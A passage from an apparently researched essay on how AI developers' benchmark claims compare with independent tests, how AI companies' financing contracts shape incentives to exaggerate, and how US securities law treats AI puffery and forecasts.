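| 27 | 20 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 22 | 32 | 16 | 16 |

If voting continues, the lucky part of the chosen variant's score shrinks. On average, it falls to half its original size once the variant has received as many new votes as it had before, and to a quarter once it has received three times as many.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were doing this kind of testing on a large scale. They analysed two million Arena contests involving 243 models, and collected a further sample between January and March 2025 to trace unnamed models to their developers. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had tested ten. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Developers did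 not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

Singh and colleagues tested how much this could matter by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its best result benefits from this kind of error. Arena's stronger argument was that the effect is small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes much larger gains from simulations, but its figures are inconsistent: about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points from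 twenty in another. The simulated gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ, and some of it is real improvement.

Arena also said that any developer could test privately and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It promised that when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and some co-authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the dispute.

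Private testing also lets developers collect the requests that visitors type and train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they trained a small model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena pointed out that the related test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to its own leaderboard.

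### OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and said it could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research institute Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested it and found that it solved about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

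The two tests differed in several ways. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch used a version of the test with 290 problems, while an earlier version had 180. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had shown in December. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, had tested the earlier model and said that every released version was smaller. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the product for speed and everyday use.

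The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set contains the smaller one. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, the released o3 would have scored only 16% on those. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the model itself or the computing power behind it. OpenAI's claim may therefore have been true of the system it tested, but people who expected to buy that system were disappointed.

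OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, and Epoch admitted that it had not explained the relationship clearly enough. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, though Epoch withheld some for independent testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on them. Wohnig and colleagues want AI to have something like the credit-rating agencies that investors rely on, but those agencies are also usually paid by the companies they rate.

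Independent tests can also contain mistakes. Epoch audited FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of its problems, and released a corrected version in June 2026, according to *Why the Leaderboard Lies*.

The evidence of overstatement is stronger for Llama 4. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena. Meta had customised this version to appeal to voters, and it gave long answers with frequent emojis. The standard version, which the public could download, ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Neighbouring models' scores often differed only slightly, so the gap in rank exaggerates the difference in quality. Meta had described its entry as experimental, but Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

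Meta denied training its models on test questions, but Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. LeCun was leaving on bad terms to found a competing company, so his account warrants some caution. Still, a senior insider's statement is better evidence of what Meta knew at the time than any outside test.

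### What larger comparisons found

Famous disputes are a poor guide to how accurate developers' scores usually are, because a score that an outside tester confirms gets little attention. Epoch AI tested one leading model from each developer on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and compared its results with the developers' scores.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) |
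|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |

None of these gaps is statistically significant. An eighth model, from Mistral, also showed no significant gap, though its published score came from an outside tester. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Its test was too imprecise to show that for any one company, since a gap would have to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. The first seven gaps average about 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Despite the Arena affair, Llama 4 did nearly as well here as Meta had said.

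A broader comparison found larger gaps. Donahue (2026), in *Close, But How Close?*, matched 194 scores that developers had published with outside scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 6.6. The gap didn't differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

One reason Epoch found smaller gaps may be that GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, which leaves a developer fewer decisions to make than a test in which a model has to write and run software. Donahue's average may also combine many small gaps with a few large ones. SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's account of its methods, presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless the distribution is very uneven. The project used AI models to match scores from different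 sources, and its own audit found 27 problems with the method.

A 5-point gap matters most when buyers or investors want to know who is ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the leading models have become more alike, so an extra 5 points can easily change their order. The gap matters less for judging whether AI is still improving. If every developer had inflated every score by 5 points for years, the scores would still rise at the true rate. To hide a slowdown, developers would have to inflate their scores by more each year.

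Developers' scores also rank models by ability fairly well, even if the scores are inflated. LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* found a correlation of 0.79 across 49 coding models between developers' scores and other evidence, which included outside tests and users' votes. However, a high correlation would not reveal an exaggeration that all the developers shared.

The main weakness of these comparisons is that few scores can be checked against another organisation's. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. A developer's score can be higher or lower than an outside tester's, and two outside testers may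 also disagree with each other.

Developers also disclosed less about how they had tested. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, and checked whether each had disclosed basic settings, such as the limit on the length of an answer. Outsiders had given only 16.6% of these details, and developers had given none. Without the settings, readers cannot tell whether a developer's higher score reflects careful testing or a set-up that favoured the model.

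Independent leaderboards can rank AI systems differently even when they measure almost the same skill. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared two leaderboards that test how well AI systems speed up software. Eight systems appeared on both, and nine of the 28 possible pairs were ranked in a different order. A developer could truthfully cite whichever ranking it preferred.

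Some recent scores have closely matched independent results. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI published test results for its Astra model on 3 September 2026 and then changed several of them. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99%. According to OpenAI, the organisation that runs the test had found 99.9% under particular conditions. On another measure, OpenAI cut the score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% within about three hours, then raised it to 83% by the next day. The changes look more like hurried checking than a plan, but OpenAI was still changing the figures when the announcement had its largest audience.

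### Claims in mathematics

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and a website tracks which remain open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post. The search was useful, but the claim was false, and specialists could see this as soon as they looked at the papers.

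Seven months later, an OpenAI model did settle a famous Erdős question by disproving his 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried, a rate that readers could not have calculated from the number of successes alone.

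The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proofs a computer could check. People had to read the other 400 or so, which can take weeks per paper. If a company can produce manuscripts faster than experts can read them, errors may survive for a while even if nobody is hiding them.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude. At 17 million lines, the proof was too long for a human to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. People still had to confirm that the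 statement at the top of the file was the real Riemann hypothesis, a far smaller task than reading the proof.

In the simple model of exaggeration, easy and certain checking makes c large. A developer that falsely claimed such a proof would be embarrassed within days, so it would gain little. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is proved even if the model failed a thousand times first, and those failures affect only the cost.

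But Lean doesn't show whether a proven result is new, which was the mistake in October 2025, or how many other problems the model failed to solve. Nor does it show how much of the credit belongs to a person and how much to the model. In Mowshowitz's account of the Riemann proof, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. A proof is also weak evidence of how well the same model would run a business, where mistakes may take months to appear. As developers prove more theorems, the room for overstatement shifts to what those proofs imply about a model's other abilities.

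### Whether the need for money explains the gaps

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that the companies describing their models as close to human also profit from that description, and that economic and political motives probably drive the overselling of test results. They cite the o3 and Llama 4 cases but don't measure whether companies oversell more when they need money.

To test that, a researcher would record how far each developer's published score exceeded an independent tester's score, and how soon afterwards the developer sold shares. None of the comparisons above does this. Donahue compares gaps by country, developer and benchmark, but not by how close a release was to a funding round.

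Donahue's data might not be enough to show whether gaps are larger shortly before a share sale. The confidence interval around the average implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If half of the 194 pairs came from releases shortly before a share sale, their average gap would have to be about 3 points larger than that of the other pairs to be distinguishable from chance. The difference would have to be larger still if errors in scores for the same model tend to go in the same direction. Frequent fundraising also makes the comparison harder, because a company that raises money twice a year spends half its time within three months of its next round.

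The date of a single claim is weak evidence that financing led a company to overstate it. Alpöge released the Riemann proof one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the claim was true. The release also came too late to raise the price at which the company sold its shares, though it could still benefit employees and earlier investors. Lawyers also restrict what companies may announce around an offering, which could affect the timing of both true and false claims.

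Comparisons between companies so far give little support to the financing explanation. Meta, which pays for its AI mainly out of advertising profits, made the best-documented flattering entry. It also had the largest gap in Epoch's table, though within the margin of error. Google's gap was about the same as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although Google needed outside money far less at the time. One model per company is too few to rule out a difference, but Meta's conduct is easier to explain by rivalry than by a shortage of cash. Ju found that rivalry widened the gap between companies' talk and their hiring in other industries.

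Universities and non-profit groups would make a better comparison, since they have no shares to sell. But high scores also bring them citations, grants and recruits. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks published between 2014 and 2024, and described cultural and competitive pressures as well as commercial ones. If non-profit groups inflated their scores as much as companies do, the incentive to sell shares could hardly be the main cause of the inflation.

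The existing evidence doesn't settle whether financing explains the gaps between developers' claims and independent tests. Singh and colleagues found no private Arena variants from academic laboratories, which fits the financing explanation, but these laboratories build fewer models and may not have known that they could test privately. Baack and colleagues included one non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI, among their 11 developers, but they studied which tests developers highlighted, not whether the scores were too high. Neither Epoch nor Donahue compares companies with non-profit groups. The Allen Institute publishes its models, data and code, so outsiders could rerun its tests and compare any gaps with those of companies that were about to sell shares.

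## What lenders and investors are paid on

Contracts set the conditions for payment. If an investor pays once an AI system reaches some level of ability, the company has a direct reason to claim that level. When a lender is repaid out of rent, bold claims about the technology help only indirectly, by making the lender more confident that the rent will arrive.

### A $35 billion loan for chips

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion of debt to buy TPUs, chips that Google develops with the chip designer Broadcom, for Anthropic's use. Anthropic was not the borrower. Quartz (2026) reported that Apollo's unit Atlas SP Partners set up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic.

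The vehicle raised its money in four layers. The table gives the terms that Dong (董), in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, relays from Bloomberg.

| Layer | Amount | Annual return | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes, sold to banks | $6.0bn | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 notes, sold mainly to insurers and similar investors | $24.0bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |
| Shares in the vehicle, held by Atlas | $0.8bn | Whatever is left | No |

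Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which uses it to pay the noteholders. If Anthropic stops paying for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips, and holders of the A notes have first claim on the proceeds. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay them, Broadcom pays the rest.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle still owes $20 billion on the A notes and $3 billion on the B notes. The outcome, in billions of dollars, depends on the price of used chips:

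| Chips sell for | A notes receive from the sale | Broadcom adds | B notes receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 22 | 20 | 0 | 2 |

Holders of the A notes get their $20 billion as long as Broadcom can pay, so they have little reason to care whether the next Claude model is good. Holders of the B notes depend on Anthropic's rent and on what the chips would sell for.

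Public documents confirm the main parts of this arrangement. Broadcom disclosed in its quarterly report that on 8 June it agreed to back a customer's lease payments over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can reduce its loss by taking over the lease or having the chips sold. The report doesn't name the customer, but a joint announcement with Apollo (2026) the next day named Anthropic and gave the sum of $35 billion. The interest rates and the size of each layer come from press reports, not company filings.

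The $29 billion is slightly less than the $30 billion of A notes, probably because Anthropic will have started paying before the last chips arrive. The $29 billion equals about eight months of Broadcom's operating cash flow at the time.

### What the lenders relied on

Some investors who bid for the debt could not see Anthropic's accounts, because it had not yet filed publicly for its IPO. Zhang (张) reports this in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*, citing the *Financial Times*. The deal went ahead anyway, which makes sense if most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom. Some investors dropped out, but Zhang attributes this to the loan being paid out in stages, which lowered their return.

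The interest rates support the same conclusion. Holders of the B notes earn 2.75 percentage points more than holders of the A2 notes. If the B holders expected to lose everything in a default and wanted no extra reward for risk, that difference would make up for a 2.5% chance of default each year. The chance they expected could be higher, since the chips would probably be worth something after a default, or lower, since investors usually want a reward for risk. Either way, these lenders thought Anthropic would very likely pay its rent for five years, and they could think so without believing anything about superintelligence.

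The credit-rating agencies also focused on Broadcom. According to Zhang, S&P judged that the guarantee slightly weakened Broadcom's credit. Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash. According to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time.

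That report covered the next such deal, in which Blackstone and three banks agreed in October 2026 to provide $63 billion to a second vehicle that will also buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the senior debt, which two people familiar with the deal put at about $43.5 billion. That leaves 31% of the financing without Broadcom's support, compared with 13% of the debt in June. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on the day the deal was announced, so lenders could by then study its revenue, and lenders without a guarantee had good reason to do so.

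Broadcom itself has to judge whether Anthropic will pay. In an April filing, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, it described Anthropic's use of the computing power as "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". That condition is about sales. Good models would help Anthropic meet it, as would a good sales team, but even a brilliant model would not be enough if nobody paid for it.

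The resale value of the chips is harder to judge, and Cape Fear Advisors found no estimate of it in any of the companies' filings. Faster progress in AI could raise it by increasing demand for computing power of every kind, or lower it by bringing better chips that make the old ones nearly worthless. A lender with a claim on used chips therefore has reason both to welcome and to fear a prediction that AI is about to improve dramatically.

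### Weak and strong borrowers

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, also borrowed in June 2026, but without a guarantor as strong as Broadcom. Its notes pay 9.625% a year and fall due in 2032 (CoreWeave, 2026). On $1 billion of debt, that costs about $39 million a year more than the A2 notes. The loans also differ in length and in what the lenders could seize, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a guarantee exactly. But both companies were financing AI hardware in the same month, when lenders had the same information about where AI was heading, so the difference in interest rates must come mostly from who had promised to pay and on what terms.

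CoreWeave also has more reason than Anthropic to worry about its lenders' opinion in 2032, when its notes fall due. The notes backed by Broadcom are repaid gradually over five years, so there is no single date on which Anthropic has to persuade their holders to lend again. CoreWeave will need new lenders if it doesn't have the cash to repay its notes. As the earlier example of a loan renewal showed, a borrower gains most from exaggeration when lenders are close to refusing. But CoreWeave would then want to exaggerate the demand for its chips rather than the abilities of other companies' models.

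Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, according to *AI泡沫多空大辩论* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets, $9.1 billion more than the cash its operations generated. But revenue from its search business alone was $63.4 billion that quarter. Lenders can expect Alphabet to repay them from advertising revenue even if its AI investments disappoint, unless AI also damages the search business. Alphabet's managers said searches in its AI Mode were still earning relatively little.

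Alphabet's shareholders were more worried. The shares fell 12% after these results, although revenue had grown by 25% and cloud revenue had doubled. Losses on investments had also reduced profit, so the spending may not explain the whole fall. Still, any pressure on Alphabet's executives to promise more from AI probably comes from shareholders.

Unlike Anthropic, which needed a supplier's credit to reassure lenders, Meta could use its own. It had a financing vehicle borrow $27.3 billion for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana and promised to support the data centre's value. According to Dong, the vehicle's debt then traded much like Meta's bonds.

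### Payments tied to revenue and deliveries

Some of Anthropic's investors have also attached conditions to their money. In April 2026, Google committed $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, Fortune (2026) reported. Contracts filed with the prospectus let Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

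This gives Anthropic a reason to report high revenue. The targets are easier to reach if they count gross sales, including what Anthropic's partners keep. US rules let companies black out some confidential terms, and Anthropic blacked out the targets. Outsiders therefore can't check whether its revenue is just above them, the way many borrowers' figures were just above the limits in their loan contracts.

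Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report that Amazon's credit line for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, so Anthropic can't unlock this money by making claims about Claude.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly. The loan would cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year commitment to lease chips, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, also from Reuters. Anthropic gives Broadcom notes in place of rent, so it never receives cash, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter.

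Rijo reports a rate of 9% on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on those issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Over five years, $10 billion of debt would grow to $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19.0 billion at the higher one. Some defaults could also make much of the lease payable at once and restrict Anthropic's use of the loan just when it needed it. Anthropic would therefore have a strong reason to hide any trouble from Broadcom.

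The notes can also turn into Anthropic shares, which gives Anthropic the same incentives as a company that sells shares. If the conversion price follows the market, $10 billion of debt becomes 100 million shares at $100 each, but only about 83 million at $120. A higher share price would then mean that existing shareholders give up less of the company for the same computing power. Anthropic withheld several of the conversion prices, so outsiders can't tell how strong this incentive is.

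### When a supplier pays its own customer

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a company that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker can report $10 billion of sales and a gross profit of $6 billion. But it has only received back the money it paid out, so overall it has exchanged chips that cost $4 billion to make for shares in its customer.

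If the developer uses the chips to earn money from outside customers, the shares may become worth far more than $10 billion. If the developer earns nothing, the chipmaker has to write off the shares and loses its earlier profit. Until then, investors may mistake the sale for evidence that customers want AI, even if neither company has said anything false.

Suppliers also have less reason than banks to be sceptical. A bank that lends $10 billion in cash must be nearly certain of repayment. A chipmaker that supplies $10 billion of chips on credit loses only the $4 billion it spent making them if the customer never pays, so it breaks even with a 40% chance of full payment. This assumes that nobody else would have bought the chips. When chips are scarce, the chipmaker gives up a cash sale to another customer and should be about as careful as a bank. Supplier credit is therefore more worrying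 when demand is weak.

Broadcom seems to have given its guarantee for competitive reasons. Campbell and Pau, writing for *The Information*, describe the guarantee as a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand for its chips, following the example of NVIDIA, which has more money to lose. Anthropic has acknowledged that Broadcom's being both supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest.

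OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, show how much of its business was circular. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, about 9% of it from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank. The other $11.9 billion came from elsewhere, so most of the demand for its products was not circular. But about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft. That was about $5 billion more than OpenAI earned from customers other than Microsoft and SoftBank, so investors' money was helping to support Microsoft's sales.

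The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned in its 2026 annual economic report that opaque AI financing makes the financial system more fragile, and singled out circular financing, according to 凤凰网. The investor Ruchir Sharma also worries about obligations that don't appear as debt. 虎嗅网's translation of his *Foreign Affairs* article, *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), gives an estimate that leases and similar commitments will add about $3 trillion to the large cloud companies' hidden debts over ten years. These warnings are mainly about who would lose money in a crash, and would apply even if every published test score were accurate.

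### Contracts that mention artificial general intelligence

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract that depended on how capable OpenAI's AI was. According to AI Productivity, if OpenAI's board decided that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft would lose its commercial licence to that technology. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most kinds of work.

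In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. That sounds like a strict test for a company that would have an operating loss of nearly $21 billion the next year. It would leave less room for exaggeration than a benchmark test, although the words "able to generate" might allow an argument about future profits.

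In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. If the panel confirmed one, Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 but would stop receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue, which was 20% according to a source cited by Quartz (2026).

Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $40 billion a year. If the panel had confirmed AGI one year earlier, OpenAI would have saved up to $8 billion at Microsoft's expense. If Microsoft owned a quarter of OpenAI, it would have recovered about $2 billion through its shares, for a net loss of about $6 billion. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to argue that it was still far away. Because the panel had to confirm a declaration, a false one was much less likely to succeed.

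The companies removed this incentive on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, the payments continue through 2030, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. He noted that only two months earlier the companies had said their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged.

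OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, although it could have saved billions of dollars by doing so. This suggests that even a large direct incentive may not produce a false claim when a powerful partner stands to lose and experts will check. It is weaker evidence about vaguer claims, such as that AGI is near, which would not have triggered the clause.

### Amazon's $35 billion condition

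Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It paid $15 billion at first and made the other $35 billion conditional on milestones. These were an IPO and a major breakthrough in AI, according to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a *Financial Times* report. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, also describes the investment as originally conditional.

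Such a condition would give OpenAI a reason to announce a breakthrough early. Amazon's interest would depend on the share price it had agreed to pay. If that price was fixed in February, Amazon would get a bargain if the breakthrough was real and overpay if it was not. Unlike Microsoft, it would therefore gain much more from an accurate judgement than from delay.

Amazon paid without waiting for either milestone. It invested $13.7 billion between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion soon afterwards, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. The old contract had stood in the way of Amazon's cloud business serving OpenAI. OpenAI also planned to buy a large amount of capacity on Amazon's Trainium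 chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). This suggests that Amazon cared more about winning a customer than about whether OpenAI had reached an AI milestone.

### How much reason debt gives to exaggerate

These contracts fit the theory that borrowers have more reason to stress demand for their products than the future of the technology. Most of the lenders who financed Anthropic's chips needed little convincing even about demand, because they had Broadcom's promise.

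Anthropic's announcement of its April agreement with Google and Broadcom fits this pattern. Anthropic (2026) justified the deal by citing "extraordinary demand" and rapid growth in its customer base, and reported that its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion. One announcement is weak evidence, especially since customers and shareholders also read it.

Debt can still encourage exaggeration by making a company more dependent on its shareholders. Anthropic's compute bills for the twelve months after September 2026 slightly exceed its annualized third-quarter revenue, even before salaries and other costs. Its cash can cover the gap for now, but if growth slowed, it might have to sell more shares at whatever price investors would pay. It would then gain more from bold claims about the future of AI than a company with no fixed bills would, even though its lenders had never asked for such claims.

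## What securities law punishes, and what the cases reveal

In the simple model of exaggeration, c measures how steeply the expected penalties rise. For companies that raise money in the United States, many of those penalties come from the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The size of the penalties depends heavily on where a statement appears and how precise it is.

### Prospectuses and everything else

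Section 11 of the 1933 Act covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. If an important fact in it is false or missing, people who bought the shares can recover losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters, but not the company, can escape liability by showing that they checked the facts with reasonable care.

The offer price limits what buyers can recover. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's prospectus contained a serious error. Someone who paid $83 in the IPO and still held the shares on 7 December, when they traded at $115.68, would have no loss to claim. If the price later fell to $60, that buyer could claim $23 a share. Someone who had paid $110 on the stock exchange could also claim at most $23. Across all 1,127 million shares, that comes to about $26 billion, less any part of the fall that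 the company could show had another cause, such as a market-wide slump.

The actual liability would probably be much smaller, because buyers suing under Section 11 must show that their shares came from the offering. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2023, and in March 2026 an appeals court relied on that rule to reject a claim over securities issued by Barclays, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026). Anyone who bought directly from an underwriter can show this easily, but it becomes very hard for other buyers once insiders' older shares are trading alongside the new ones. At Anthropic, some of those older shares became available within days, so many people who bought on the exchange may be unable to use Section 11.

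Rule 10b-5, issued under the 1934 Act, also covers interviews, blog posts, earnings calls and private presentations, and it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. But investors who sue under it must prove more: that the statement was false and important, that it caused their loss, and that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about the truth.

A company's need for money does little to prove fraudulent intent. Courts have generally held that wanting to raise capital or support the share price doesn't suggest fraud, because almost every company wants to do so. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* describes a pending case that could change this in AI cases. If the judge lets it proceed, investors may be able to establish intent by showing that a company exploited the market's demand for AI-driven growth.

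A company preparing an IPO must also limit its publicity. Before it files a registration statement, it may sound out large investors, but it generally may not promote the shares to the public, and an interview that stirs up interest can count as promotion. After filing, it can pitch to investors in person, but written sales material must follow the rules for prospectuses. It can keep publishing ordinary product news if it has published similar news before and aims it at customers. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before Google's IPO. Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for what the founders had said.

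Because of these limits, a company that makes fewer bold statements in the months before its IPO may simply be listening to its lawyers.

### Forecasts, vague praise and silence

Since 1995 a federal law has protected listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts. A company is protected if it identifies the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This safe harbour doesn't cover IPOs or private companies such as OpenAI, which have to rely on a similar but less certain protection that judges have developed for forecasts with specific warnings.

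Courts also reject claims over puffery, meaning statements too vague to prove true or false. *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026) gives the example of the dental company Align, which had called China a "great growth market". An appeals court treated this as ordinary corporate optimism.

Here is how the rules would probably apply to three invented sentences about an AI model:

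| Sentence | In an IPO prospectus | In an interview with a listed company's chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is a historic leap in intelligence." | Puffery | Puffery |
| "Our model resolves 80% of support requests without human help." | If false, the company is liable even for an honest mistake | If false, the company is liable if the executive knew or was reckless |
| "By 2028 our models will do the work of a senior engineer." | No safe harbour, but investors must usually show that the company didn't believe it or hid facts that undermined it | Protected if it comes with meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove the executive knew it was false |

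In the model, c is large for a precise claim about the present and close to zero for vague praise. A company that wants to impress investors with little legal risk should therefore talk about historic leaps and make predictions about 2028. Critics of AI companies complain most about such claims, which the law does least to discourage.

A suit against General Motors over its Cruise self-driving cars shows where judges draw the line between puffery and statements investors can sue over. Investors objected to statements that the cars were truly "driverless" and safer than human drivers. The judge dismissed some of the claims as puffery but let investors pursue the allegation that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight the cars needed, according to *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026).

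Investors may lose a case even when a company's claim about its AI includes a specific number. The software company GitLab had told investors "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers", and investors sued, saying it had overhyped its AI and the demand for it. In August 2025 a judge dismissed the case, finding that the statements were forecasts or puffery and that the investors had shown neither falsity nor intent. Polek doubts that investors ignore such language, since share prices respond to what companies say about AI. Li similarly finds that prices rise slightly after companies talk about AI.

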